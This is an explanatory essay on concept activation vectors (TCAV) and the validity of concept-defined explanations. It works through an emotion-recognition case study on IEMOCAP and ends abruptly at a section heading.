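# Concepts defined by assumption in concept-based explanations of neural networks

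## How a set of examples defines a concept

A neural network that sorts photographs turns each picture into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, ending with one number per class. The numbers in between have no labels, and concept-based explanation methods connect them with ideas people already have, such as "striped", "female" or "high-pitched voice". The analyst picks an idea, looks for a trace of it inside the network, and measures whether that trace pushes the network towards a particular answer. Saliency maps, an older method, highlight the pixels that mattered for one picture but don't identify what the network responded to there.

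Most work in this line builds on Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In their running example, an analyst wants to know whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. The network has no output for stripes, so the analyst supplies a set of pictures of stripes and a comparison set. The calculation doesn't use the word "striped", so the concept it stands for is whatever distinguishes the first set from the second.

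### From two piles of pictures to a score

The analyst first gathers a concept set, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of counterexamples that lack the concept. The concept set can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine for one test, and existing labelled collections for others. The counterexamples are usually random photographs, but an analyst can also compare stripes with rival textures such as dots and meshes. Rival textures define the concept more narrowly, because almost any busy texture would stand out against random photographs.

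The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer, $l$. Each picture produces $m$ numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in $m$-dimensional space. The analyst fits a linear classifier to the two sets of points, which gives a flat boundary with most of the striped pictures on one side and most of the counterexamples on the other. The concept direction, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

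Zebras come in only now. For each zebra photograph the analyst computes how the network's zebra output would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along the arrow:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $C$ the concept (striped), $k$ the class (zebra) and $l$ the layer. The function $f_l$ is the part of the network up to that layer, so $f_l(x)$ gives the photograph's activations. The function $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from those activations to the output for class $k$. The arrow is $v_C^l$, scaled to length one, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. On the right, $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each activation. The dot multiplies the gradient and the arrow entry by entry and sums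 the results. $S$ is a directional derivative. If it is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for that photograph.

The last step is a count:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs with positive } S}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs}}$$

The class-$k$ inputs are those labelled $k$, here the zebra photographs, and $S$ is the directional derivative from the first formula, computed for each one. If the step raises the output for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 1 means that the step raises the output for nearly all inputs, a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none, and a score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

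The count uses only the sign of each effect, so a photograph on which the step has a barely detectable effect counts as much as one on which the effect is large. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the network is linear after a given layer, as it usually is after the last pooling layer of an image classifier, the gradient at that layer is the same for every input. The sign is then also the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1, and a score of 1 does not measure how many zebras are individually sensitive to stripes.

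TCAV does work where the right answer is known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written across the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which had relied on them. For the two classes they report, cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" matched the test results. But the researchers had added the captions themselves, so they could be sure that the caption examples showed captions, and few concepts have examples that certain.

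### What the significance test can rule out

A random handful of photographs, set against another random handful, will also yield a direction and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a test. The analyst refits the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a fresh batch of random counterexamples, and obtains a TCAV score from each fit. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of these scores with 0.5:

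$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ the number of fits. The test is two-sided because a concept may count for a class or against it. If $t$ lies far enough from zero, the analyst treats the concept as related to the class, and otherwise discards the direction. In one of the image networks this removed a layer at which "dotted" had scored high for zebras.

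So the test is a filter for meaningless directions, the kind that swing about with every new batch of random photographs. It is a loose filter. With 500 fits, a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a $t$ of about 3.4, which passes easily, although a score of 0.53 hardly supports any claim about what the network relies on. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on pairings that ought to fail: colours for the class "apron" and textures for the class "great white shark". Every one of them passed. As a replacement they proposed a permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles the concept labels among the pictures, refits, and checks whether the real direction gives a more extreme score than the shuffled ones. After correction for multiple tests, none of the pairings passed that. (They chose these classes because they looked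 intuitively unrelated to the concepts. That a network ignores colour when it recognises aprons is itself an expectation.)

Neither test shows whether the direction is named correctly. The refits use different counterexamples but the same concept set. If most of the "striped" photographs show animals on grass, all 500 fits include the grass, and the 500 scores can agree closely even if the directions represent a mixture of stripes and grass.

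In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted a classifier for "horse" in the usual way, with 50 pictures that contained a horse and 50 that did not. They ran it on other horseless pictures, collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing a horse, and fitted a second classifier with these in place of the horse pictures, so that its training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained without the concept still recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The directions from the two kinds of classifier had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", two different things found in similar rooms, reached only 0.44. Much of what an ordinary concept direction picks up may therefore be other things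 that often appear with the concept.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that anyone who names a direction after its examples assumes that the name describes everything the direction encodes. If a "striped" direction also encodes "red", its TCAV score mixes the effects of both, with no sign of this to the analyst. They also found that, in a skin-cancer network, choosing different counterexamples could substantially change a direction's meaning. The choice of counterexamples gets little attention. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the usual choice "rather arbitrary", and they built an attack that manipulates the direction to drive the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1.

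### Three ways to label an example

The concept set alone defines the concept, so it matters how each example got its label. Suppose a cook wants to assemble a set of hot sauces. The cook could take every bottle from the shelf marked "hot". These would be assumed labels, because they come from a rule or an expectation and nobody checks the individual bottles. The cook could instead have a laboratory measure the chilli content and call every sauce above a chosen figure hot, which gives threshold labels. Or a panel of tasters could rate each sauce for heat, which gives measured labels.

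A threshold label seems more reliable than it is because it is based on a real measurement. Two nearly identical sauces can get opposite labels if they fall on either side of the threshold. The measured quantity may also differ from the one the concept names. Sugar can mask chilli, for example, so a sauce's chilli content may not match how hot it tastes. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave a similar example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, observing that a researcher who studies hunger as a bodily need will not accept hours since the last meal as its equivalent, because the animal may have used more or less energy in that time.

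All three kinds of label appear in work on concept directions. Images from a search engine have assumed labels unless someone checks them. For the concept "red", Pfau and colleagues took the 100 images with the highest intensity in the red channel, which amounts to a threshold. Taken literally, that rule would include a photograph of snow, because white pixels also have the maximum red value. Aslam and colleagues took their skin-lesion concepts from annotations of each image, but they had a chatbot write the examples for a "neutral" text concept, so those labels come from the request.

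### Construct validity

Psychologists have long asked whether a score measures the concept it is named after, because they cannot measure concepts such as anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the relevant evidence in terms of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that concept. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. Reporting this as a fact about sweating needs no further justification. But if an investigator claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition instead. The investigator then needs further evidence, such as a correlation with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and no correlation with career aims.

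Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence involved. Convergent evidence shows that different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of something else. Their example of a failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The scores had some meaning, but they gave no reason to name social intelligence as a separate trait.

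Convergent and discriminant evidence apply fairly directly to concept directions. Convergent evidence would be two independently collected sets of striped photographs that lead to the same conclusion about zebras. For discriminant evidence, *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a usable rule. Measures of correlated concepts may correlate, but a score should not change with the other concept when the target concept is held fixed. For example, the "striped" score should be the same whether a striped shirt is photographed on grass or on pavement. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on social measures built from numerical representations of text, treats stability as a prerequisite and discriminant evidence as the main diagnostic. High classification accuracy, the figure that papers on concept directions most often report, is neither, because it shows that the direction predicts the labels,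 which the horseless horse classifiers also did.

### Five explanations of a mismatch

An analyst who computes a TCAV score usually expects a particular result, such as that stripes matter for zebras and dots do not. A mismatch occurs when the network's measured sensitivity differs from that expectation. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the concept, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. They called this theory a nomological network, meaning the laws that relate a concept to other concepts and to observable things. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends the nomological account of validity for current language models against two rival accounts. An awkward consequence of the nomological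 account is that a failed prediction counts against all the assumptions behind it together, and the failure alone does not show which one is wrong.

For concept directions it helps to cut the chain into five links.

1. The examples do not show the concept. The photographs filed under "striped" contain few stripes, or the bottles on the "hot" shelf are mild. Ratings of the examples themselves would settle it.
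2. The fitted direction follows something correlated with the concept. The examples do show stripes, but they also show grass, and the classifier found grass easier. To detect this one needs inputs in which stripes and grass vary separately.
3. The network does not use the concept, or not in the way the analyst supposed. This is the reading that makes a mismatch a discovery about the network, and the one Kim and colleagues favoured when a model for retinal disease departed from a doctor's rules.
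4. The expectation about the task was wrong. An analyst may expect "red" to matter for fire engines when half the fire engines in the training data are yellow. The network is then right and the analyst is not.
5. The score is noise, and another run would have given another answer.

These can occur together, and a researcher who wants to report something about the network has a motive to stop at the third. Establishing the third takes more than a direction that predicts the labels, because a network can encode a concept, in the sense that a classifier can read it off the activations, without its output depending on that concept. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) fitted directions for capitulation, in which a language model flips its answer, and then removed each direction to see whether the flips became rarer. In a small model, Qwen-1.5B, the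 direction predicted capitulation significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.632, but removing it changed nothing. In another model, removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced flips by a modest 4.8 percentage points.

### How much of a score is noise

Noise is the easiest of the five explanations to check, so it makes sense to check it first. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied how a concept direction varies when the concept set stays fixed and the random counterexamples change. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of counterexamples. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models, with $N$ between 10 and 300, were consistent with this result.

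In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant even as the direction became more stable, so an analyst might see 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They attribute this to the sign count. Some inputs have a directional derivative at or very near zero, and a tiny change in the direction flips its sign.

Aslam and colleagues found large variation between fits when they tested the concept "necktie" on a network that separates blond from non-blond hair. They fitted a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier, 30 times per layer. At one late layer the mean score was 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. A standard deviation that large is possible only if the scores sit at the two ends of the scale, and 16 scores of 1 with 14 scores of 0 reproduce both figures exactly. On that reading, no single fit was neutral, even though the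 mean was close to neutral. In about half the fits, neckties pushed every non-blond face towards the non-blond class, and in the other half they pushed none. For the same network and concept, they report much steadier scores when the direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. With that method, every layer of the three image networks in the test scored 1.000 with no variation.

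Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed stock of counterexamples into several modest batches, fitting one direction per batch, and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose using the whole stock to estimate one direction well and changing how the derivatives are counted. Each derivative $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$ instead of a 1 whenever it is positive, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. A derivative near zero then contributes about one half. Under a Gaussian model, they prove that a suitable $\alpha$ gives the same mean as the averaged scores with no larger variance. Their proposal seems more principled because it removes the jump at zero that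 causes the problem, but most published results rely on the averaged score.

A split-half check of the direction itself, rather than the score, is simple. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies one to concept directions derived from stories that each show one pole of a concept, such as warmth or coldness. Each half of the stories, 500 per pole, gives its own direction, and the angle between the two directions measures the noise. For every concept in three language models, the gap to the nearest neighbouring concept was more than 2.4 times that noise. The directions for "warmth" and "empathy" can therefore be told apart, even though their cosine similarity was 0.943 in one of the models. Campbell and Fiske would call this reliability, the agreement of two measurements made in nearly the same way. Both halves come from the same set of stories, so if warmth is mixed up with good manners in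 those stories, it will be in both directions too.

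## Facial expressions chosen by level of arousal

In *Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors*, Asokan, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied what a network relies on when it predicts a speaker's emotion from video, sound and words. They tested three concepts: the pitch of the voice, the sentiment of the words, and the departure of a face from its neutral state, which they called "variations in physiognomy". For the face concept, they expected an excited person to usually look livelier than a calm one, so they chose examples by each clip's emotion label instead of measuring faces. The concept labels are therefore assumed, and they had also trained the network on those emotion labels.

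### The recordings and the network

The clips come from a database of acted conversations that Busso, Bulut and colleagues describe in *IEMOCAP* (2008). Five pairs of actors, each a man and a woman, performed scripted plays and improvised scenes, such as a quarrel with an airline over lost luggage. The video runs about twelve hours and is cut into 10,039 speaking turns averaging 4.5 seconds. Three students watched the turns in conversation order, with the sound on, and each chose an emotion for every turn. The majority choice became the label. Asokan and colleagues used six labels: happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated. They trained the network on 121 conversations, containing 4,290 utterances, and tested it on 31 others.

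Their network was a bidirectional contextual LSTM (BC-LSTM). An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. A bidirectional LSTM also reads the sequence backwards, so its prediction for one utterance can draw on what comes before and after it. The BC-LSTM processes video, sound and transcript in separate LSTMs, then combines their outputs in a final LSTM. The network chose the right emotion for 57.5% of utterances with all three inputs, 53.7% with the transcript alone, 47.4% with sound alone and 41.7% with video alone. Guessing among six equally common emotions would be right about 17% of the time, so the network did learn something from the video, though less than from the words or the voices.

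The researchers computed TCAV scores at two places in this network. One was the LSTM layer that handles a single kind of input, in this case the video. The other was a layer after the point where the network joins all three inputs. I'll call them

 the video layer and the joint layer.

### Which emotions scored high

In the psychology of emotion, arousal is how activated a person is, from calm to excited. It is separate from valence, how pleasant the feeling is, so joy and anger can both be high in arousal. Asokan and colleagues assumed that emotions of medium to high arousal, such as excitement, joy and anger, move the face further from its resting state.

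The researchers built the concept set from 2,200 utterances labelled happy, excited or frustrated, three classes they chose after looking through a small number of the videos. The counterexamples were 2,200 utterances labelled neutral. Neither set includes anger or sadness. The researchers plot the resulting scores as bars, without printing the numbers, and describe them in words. The table compares that description with what the assumption implies.

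| Emotion | Role in the examples | Expected score | Video layer | Joint layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | concept set | high | among the highest | high |
| Excited | concept set | high | among the highest | lower |
| Frustrated | concept set | high | lower | lower |
| Neutral | counterexamples | low | not as expected | lower |
| Angry | neither | high | lower | lower |
| Sad | neither | low | lower | high |

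Asokan and colleagues write that the video layer confirms their assumption, because happy and excited scored highest while sad, angry and frustrated scored lower. But they assume that anger moves the face, so anger should have scored high. Frustration should have scored high too, because the concept set included frustrated utterances. They later list frustration and neutral as exceptions, but still count anger as confirming the assumption.

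The rows for anger and sadness are the most informative because neither emotion was used to define the direction. Of the four predictions for these two emotions at two layers, only the prediction that sadness would score low at the video layer was correct.

The researchers offer two explanations for the exceptions. One is that the concept set was only an approximation, since they had no quantitative measure of facial change. The other is that the network performs poorly on video. Both are plausible, and the study could not distinguish between them. The odd scores may therefore be evidence that the network makes poor use of faces, or they may be largely uninformative about how it treats faces because the examples do not show the concept.

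The joint layer's activations combine video, sound and words, and the examples are whole utterances that differ in all three. A classifier at this layer can therefore separate happy utterances from neutral ones by their words, the input on which the network does best. The high score for sadness at this layer may also be unrelated to facial expressions.

The significance test does not reveal any of this. Asokan and colleagues drew 50 random sets of examples, gave them random labels, fitted a direction to each, and compared the scores with those of the real concept in two-sided t-tests. They counted a concept as significant for an emotion if it differed from 40 of the 50 random ones. The face concept was significant for all six emotions at both layers, although the paper's conclusion states that no single concept was. A random split puts happy and neutral utterances on both sides in similar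 proportions, so its direction has no systematic relation to the classes. The face concept separates happy, excited and frustrated utterances from neutral ones, so it would be surprising if it failed the test in a network trained to tell those emotions apart.

### How class labels can produce the scores

In the zebra example, "striped" is not one of the network's classes, so the pictures of stripes add information from outside those classes. The face concept adds none, because its concept set consists of three of the network's own classes and its counterexamples are a fourth. The direction is therefore a contrast between classes. A toy network shows how much of the result this contrast can determine.

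Suppose a layer has only two activations, so that each utterance is a point on a flat sheet. The network assigns an utterance to the emotion whose average point is nearest. If $a$ is the utterance's point and $m_k$ the mean of class $k$, the squared distance between them is

$$\|a - m_k\|^2 = \|a\|^2 - 2\,m_k \cdot a + \|m_k\|^2$$

The term $\|a\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest value of

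$$h_k(a) = m_k \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2$$

This is the network's output for class $k$. Its gradient is $m_k$, so each class's weights are simply its mean.

Let the means be $(-1,-1)$ for neutral, $(3,1)$ for happy, $(3,-1)$ for excited, $(0,3)$ for frustrated and $(-1,-2)$ for sad. For the concept direction, take the difference between the averages of the two sets, as *ConEx* (2026) does in a method for highlighting concepts in pictures. With equal numbers of happy, excited and frustrated utterances, the concept set averages $(2,1)$, and the direction is

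$$v = (2,1) - (-1,-1) = (3,2)$$

Scaling $v$ to length one would not change any signs, so it can stay as it is. The directional derivative for each class is $m_k \cdot v$:

- happy: $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 11$
- excited: $3 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = 7$
- frustrated: $0 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 6$
- neutral: $-1 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = -5$
- sad: $-1 \times 3 - 2 \times 2 = -7$

The gradient is the same for every input, so each TCAV score is either 1 or 0. It is 1 for the three chosen emotions and 0 for neutral and sad. No facts about faces went into the calculation, and the scores would be the same if the analyst had named the concept "hand gestures" or "loud voice". An analyst could still report from these scores that the network relies on facial movement to recognise happiness, excitement and frustration, as expected.

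Writing the direction out in terms of the class means shows where the result comes from:

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(m_k \cdot m_{\text{happy}} + m_k \cdot m_{\text{excited}} + m_k \cdot m_{\text{frustrated}}\right) - m_k \cdot m_{\text{neutral}}$$

If $k$ is one of the chosen emotions, one of the three products in the bracket is $m_k \cdot m_k$, which cannot be negative. Putting a class into the concept set therefore pushes its own score up. For the neutral class the last term becomes $-\|m_{\text{neutral}}\|^2$, which pushes its score down.

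Other terms can outweigh that push. If the frustrated mean moves to $(-3,1)$ and the other means stay the same, the concept set averages $(1, \tfrac{1}{3})$, and the direction is $(2, \tfrac{4}{3})$, which points the same way as $(3,2)$. But the derivative for frustration is then $-6 + \tfrac{4}{3}$, or about $-4.7$, so its score falls to 0 even though frustrated utterances still make up a third of the concept set. Happy and excited lie on one side of the plane and frustrated on the other, and the average falls on the side with two of the three emotions. Asokan and colleagues found a similar pattern at the video layer, with high scores for happy and excited and a lower one for frustrated. In the toy example, the pattern appears without any assumption that frustrated people keep their faces still.

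The BC-LSTM is more complicated than the toy model, so the published scores may have arisen differently. But the toy model shows that high scores for happy and excited are likely whether or not the network responds to facial movement, so those scores are weak evidence that it does.

### Whether arousal moves the face

The assumption behind the concept set could still be true. If happy, excited and frustrated speakers move their faces more than neutral ones, the examples contain the intended difference, along with any other differences between those emotions.

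Some motion-capture evidence supports the arousal assumption. Busso and Narayanan (2006), in *Interplay between linguistic and affective goals in facial expression during emotional utterances*, attached 102 markers to an actress's face and had her read the same sentences in a neutral, sad, happy and angry manner. They measured the markers' average distance from their mean positions within each sentence. In the lower face, this was 3.15 for neutral speech, 4.21 for happy and 4.59 for angry. In the upper face, it more than doubled, from 0.66 for neutral to 1.47 for both happy and angry. Sad speech moved the lower face less than neutral speech did. These results make it harder to treat the network's low score for anger as a confirmation. But the measurements come from one actress following instructions, and she did not perform excitement or frustration.

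Talking moves the mouth, so when the actress spoke neutrally, her lower face moved nearly five times as much as her upper face. The people in the neutral counterexamples are also talking, because Busso and colleagues cut the IEMOCAP recordings into stretches of active speech, yet Asokan and colleagues describe these examples as showing the neutral resting face. Mariooryad (2013) points out that a recognition system can mistake the mouth shape of the sound "ey" for a smile. Neutrality is also hard to recognise from a moving face. Metallinou, Busso and colleagues (2010) reached about 75% accuracy for happiness but only 35% for neutrality in *Visual emotion recognition using compact facial representations and viseme information*.

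Some of the counterexamples may not be neutral. Busso and colleagues' turn counts and percentages imply that about 1,700 turns in the whole database have a majority label of neutral, fewer than the 2,200 neutral counterexamples. Asokan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they chose whole videos with the most utterances under the desired labels, then converted each video's activations into a list of utterances. If they kept everything in those videos, the list would include other emotions, and perhaps empty positions from shorter conversations.

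Evidence from IEMOCAP's own markers is less favourable to the assumption. In *Multimodal Emotion Coupling via Speech-to-Facial and Bodily Gestures in Dyadic Interaction*, Herbuela and Nagai (2025) measured how far the markers moved from one frame to the next. Happy and neutral speech generally involved more movement than angry speech, and sad speech involved a lot of mouth movement when the other actor was silent. Whether both actors were talking at once accounted for about a quarter of the variation in mouth movement, about twice as much as emotion did.

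These results are not conclusive either. Herbuela and Nagai took the emotion categories from a speech model's predictions, so some of the "angry" speech may not be angry. Movement from frame to frame is also different from distance from a neutral face, since someone who holds a scowl for three seconds is far from neutral but hardly moves.

*Spatiotemporal Emotional Synchrony in Dyadic Interactions* (Herbuela and Nagai, 2025) used neural networks to estimate arousal in the face and voice, moment by moment, in the same database. The average correlation between the two was 0.005 when one person spoke and -0.01 when both did. Errors in either model would weaken the correlation, as would a smile that comes slightly before the words. Even so, arousal in the voice is a poor guide to whether the face will look aroused at the same moment.

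Psychologists have mostly studied a related question, whether each emotion has its own characteristic facial expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People make the expected expression for each of these more often than chance, but not consistently enough when they feel the emotion, or rarely enough when they don't, for the expression to be a reliable sign of the emotion. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry and also move their faces in other meaningful ways.

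This does not refute the assumption about arousal, which concerns how much a face moves rather than which expression it forms. An angry person who does not scowl may still look far from neutral. But the review does undermine using a label to choose a particular clip, because we cannot tell what the face is doing in an utterance just from knowing that it is angry or happy. Actors' expressions vary too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyses photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Of these three emotions, the face concept includes only happiness.

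Later work has found more regularity, at least in averages. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, although individuals varied a great deal. This may support the face concept, because a concept direction also depends on averages, and individual differences may cancel out across 2,200 utterances on each side. However, averaging preserves every consistent difference between the two sets, so gestures or the shape of a smile could contribute as much as the amount of movement.

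Excitement and frustration, two of the three emotions in the concept set, are still poorly studied. *From seeing to showing* notes that researchers have studied how people perceive facial expressions more than how they produce them. Strong feelings also don't have to show on the face. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy and regret among emotions with no distinctive facial expression, and argues that whether an emotion has one depends on how showing it helped or harmed our ancestors.

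### How to measure departure from a neutral face

Asokan and colleagues could have measured the concept with the database they already had. In each IEMOCAP recording, one of the two actors wore 53 facial markers, and eight cameras tracked the markers at 120 frames per second. At the start of each session the actors held a neutral expression for about two seconds, which Busso and colleagues suggest using to define a neutral pose. They also corrected the marker positions for head movement. USC, which made the recordings, lists the facial motion capture among the available data.

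With these data, the average departure from neutral during an utterance $u$ is

$$D_u = \frac{1}{T_u}\sum_{t=1}^{T_u}\frac{1}{53}\sum_{j=1}^{53}\left\|p_j(t) - p_j^0\right\|$$

where $T_u$ is the number of frames, $p_j(t)$ the position of marker $j$ in frame $t$, and $p_j^0$ its position in the same actor's neutral pose. A held scowl gives a high value, as it should. Talking raises the value too, so an analyst would do well to compare different performances of the same scripted lines, or to use only the markers on the brow and forehead.

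Measuring facial departure alone would not remove the circularity. If the analyst put the utterances with the highest values in the concept set, and most of them were happy, the direction would again contrast happy with the rest. To avoid this, the analyst can put the utterances with the most facial departure from each emotion in the concept set, and use the same number with the least from that emotion as counterexamples. Differences between the emotions then cancel out.

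Suppose that in the toy network, with its original means, a lively face shifts an utterance's activations by $(0,1)$ and a still face by $(0,-1)$, whatever the emotion. The direction is then $(0,2)$, and the derivatives are 2 for happy, -2 for excited, 6 for frustrated, -2 for neutral and -4 for sad. Excitement, which scored 1 when the class labels defined the concept, now scores 0. This result depends on how the layer responds to faces, and the class labels could not have produced it.

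IEMOCAP also has ratings of arousal, which it calls "activation". Two people rated the turns from 1 (calm) to 5 (excited), and they had covered about 85.5% of the data by the time of the 2008 paper. Their agreement was modest, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.607, compared with 0.809 for valence. (Alpha measures how consistent the raters' scores are with each other, and its maximum is 1.) The raters could hear the speakers, so a high rating may reflect a raised voice, and the ratings cannot replace a measurement of the face. But an analyst could use them to test the assumption by checking whether $D_u$ rises with the activation rating, both across all utterances and within each emotion. Busso and colleagues report that displays with the same emotion label can differ significantly, which is a reason to check within emotions.

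The markers cover only one actor at a time, but ordinary cameras filmed both, so an analyst could code the other actor's facial movements from the video. Psychologists divide these movements into action units, which are visible muscle movements such as pulling the corners of the lips up (action unit 12) or down (action unit 15). Li and Mahmoud (2025), in *Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling*, use action units as the concepts in a network that recognises facial expressions. They also train the network with maps of where each unit appears on the face, so that it learns to look for the unit in the right place.

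The number and strength of active facial action units would give another measure of how far a face departs from neutral. Unlike distance from neutral, action units also distinguish a smile from a scowl, so they could show whether a "lively face" direction is actually a "smile" direction. A high score for happy faces and a low score for angry ones would fit a smile direction rather well.

### Concepts without example sets

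Asokan and colleagues suggest that future work could instead discover concepts automatically, without choosing examples for them. People would not have to annotate examples, and the class labels would no longer define the concept. Sounding Future's *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with music. Verena Praher and Verena Szojak used a collection of 900 pieces, divided equally into four groups by valence and arousal, and trained a network to predict a piece's group. Its accuracy was 73.4%.

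They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations at each layer. This method finds a small number of patterns that approximately reproduce all the activations when added together in different amounts. Each pattern is a candidate concept that does not yet have a name.

To test whether the patterns meant anything to people, Praher and Szojak played ten sets of four clips to 13 listeners, all of whom had learned an instrument. Three clips in each set came from the pieces in which a pattern was strongest, and the fourth came from the piece in which it was weakest. The listeners had to pick the odd one out and describe what the other three had in common. They picked correctly 76.15% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but the rate for individual sets ranged from 30.77% to 100%. The descriptions centred on genre in one set that everyone solved, but had no common theme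 in the hardest set.

This is better evidence than an assumed label, because people listened to the examples before anyone named the concept. But the test is easy, since each set compares the strongest examples of a pattern with the weakest one, and most music lies in between. Praher and Szojak write that the extracted concepts have no meaning unless people label them. They also tried to name the patterns automatically by correlating them with computed properties of the sound, but the listeners had described the music in different terms.

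Expectations can return when the analyst interprets the scores. One pattern, which listeners described as energetic, fast-paced and loud, scored 0.70 for the group of tense and angry pieces. Praher and Szojak find this intuitively compatible with those emotions. The description does fit, but the listeners also mentioned distorted guitars and aggressive vocals, so the pattern might track a style of music that happens to be common among the angry pieces. Similarly, a discovered pattern that viewers agreed to call "lively face" might still follow the mouth movements of fast speech, and an analyst would need the markers to find out.

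## Voice pitch cut at 250 hertz

Asokan and colleagues measured voices but not faces. Pitch depends mainly on the fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, counted in hertz (Hz). They ran an automatic pitch estimator on each utterance and put the utterance in the concept set if the estimate exceeded 250 Hz. They obtained 620 high-pitched examples (about 27% of the utterances) and 1,706 counterexamples. These threshold labels look like an improvement on the assumed labels of the face concept. Pitch is also one of the sound features that the network takes as input, so the network at least has access to it.

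### Which emotions scored high

The researchers expected anger and excitement to go with high pitch, and sadness with low pitch. They computed scores at the layer that handles only sound (the sound layer) and at the joint layer. They give numbers only for the scores they discuss. The table also shows which emotions the examples came from, because the paper gives two different accounts.

| Emotion | Role according to the text | Role according to the paper's table | Sound layer | Joint layer |
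|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | high pitch | none | 0.865 | no number given |
| Frustrated | high pitch | high pitch | 0.726 | 0.875 |
| Excited | high pitch | high pitch | lower | not significant |
| Happy | none | high pitch | lower | 0.843 |
| Sad | low pitch | none | lower | 1 |
| Neutral | low pitch | low pitch | lower | 0.988, not significant |

The 250 Hz rule assigned the final labels, so neither account shows which label a given utterance received. As with the face concept, the lists of emotions probably determined the pool of videos before the researchers applied the cut. But the disagreement affects how to interpret the best result, anger's 0.865. If angry utterances supplied many of the high-pitched examples, part of that number may come from the class labels, as in the toy network for the face concept. If anger was not in the pool, the number is better evidence that the network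 associates anger with a high voice.

At the joint layer, the two emotions that should have scored lowest have the two highest printed scores. Asokan and colleagues suggest that this happened because some happy and sad utterances in the recordings are higher in pitch than some utterances with more aroused emotions. This overlap would weaken the link between pitch and emotion, but it does not explain a score of 1 for sadness. That score means that a step towards "high pitch" made the network more likely to output "sad" for every sad utterance.

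The expectation about sad voices is probably not the problem. *Analysis of Emotionally Salient Aspects of Fundamental Frequency for Emotion Detection* (Busso, Lee and Narayanan, 2009) cites a review of 104 studies, which found that pitch was higher and more variable in anger and happiness, and lower and less variable in sadness. In the paper's own comparison of three databases of acted speech, anger and happiness differed clearly from neutral speech, while sadness resembled it.

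### How a score of 0.988 can fail the test

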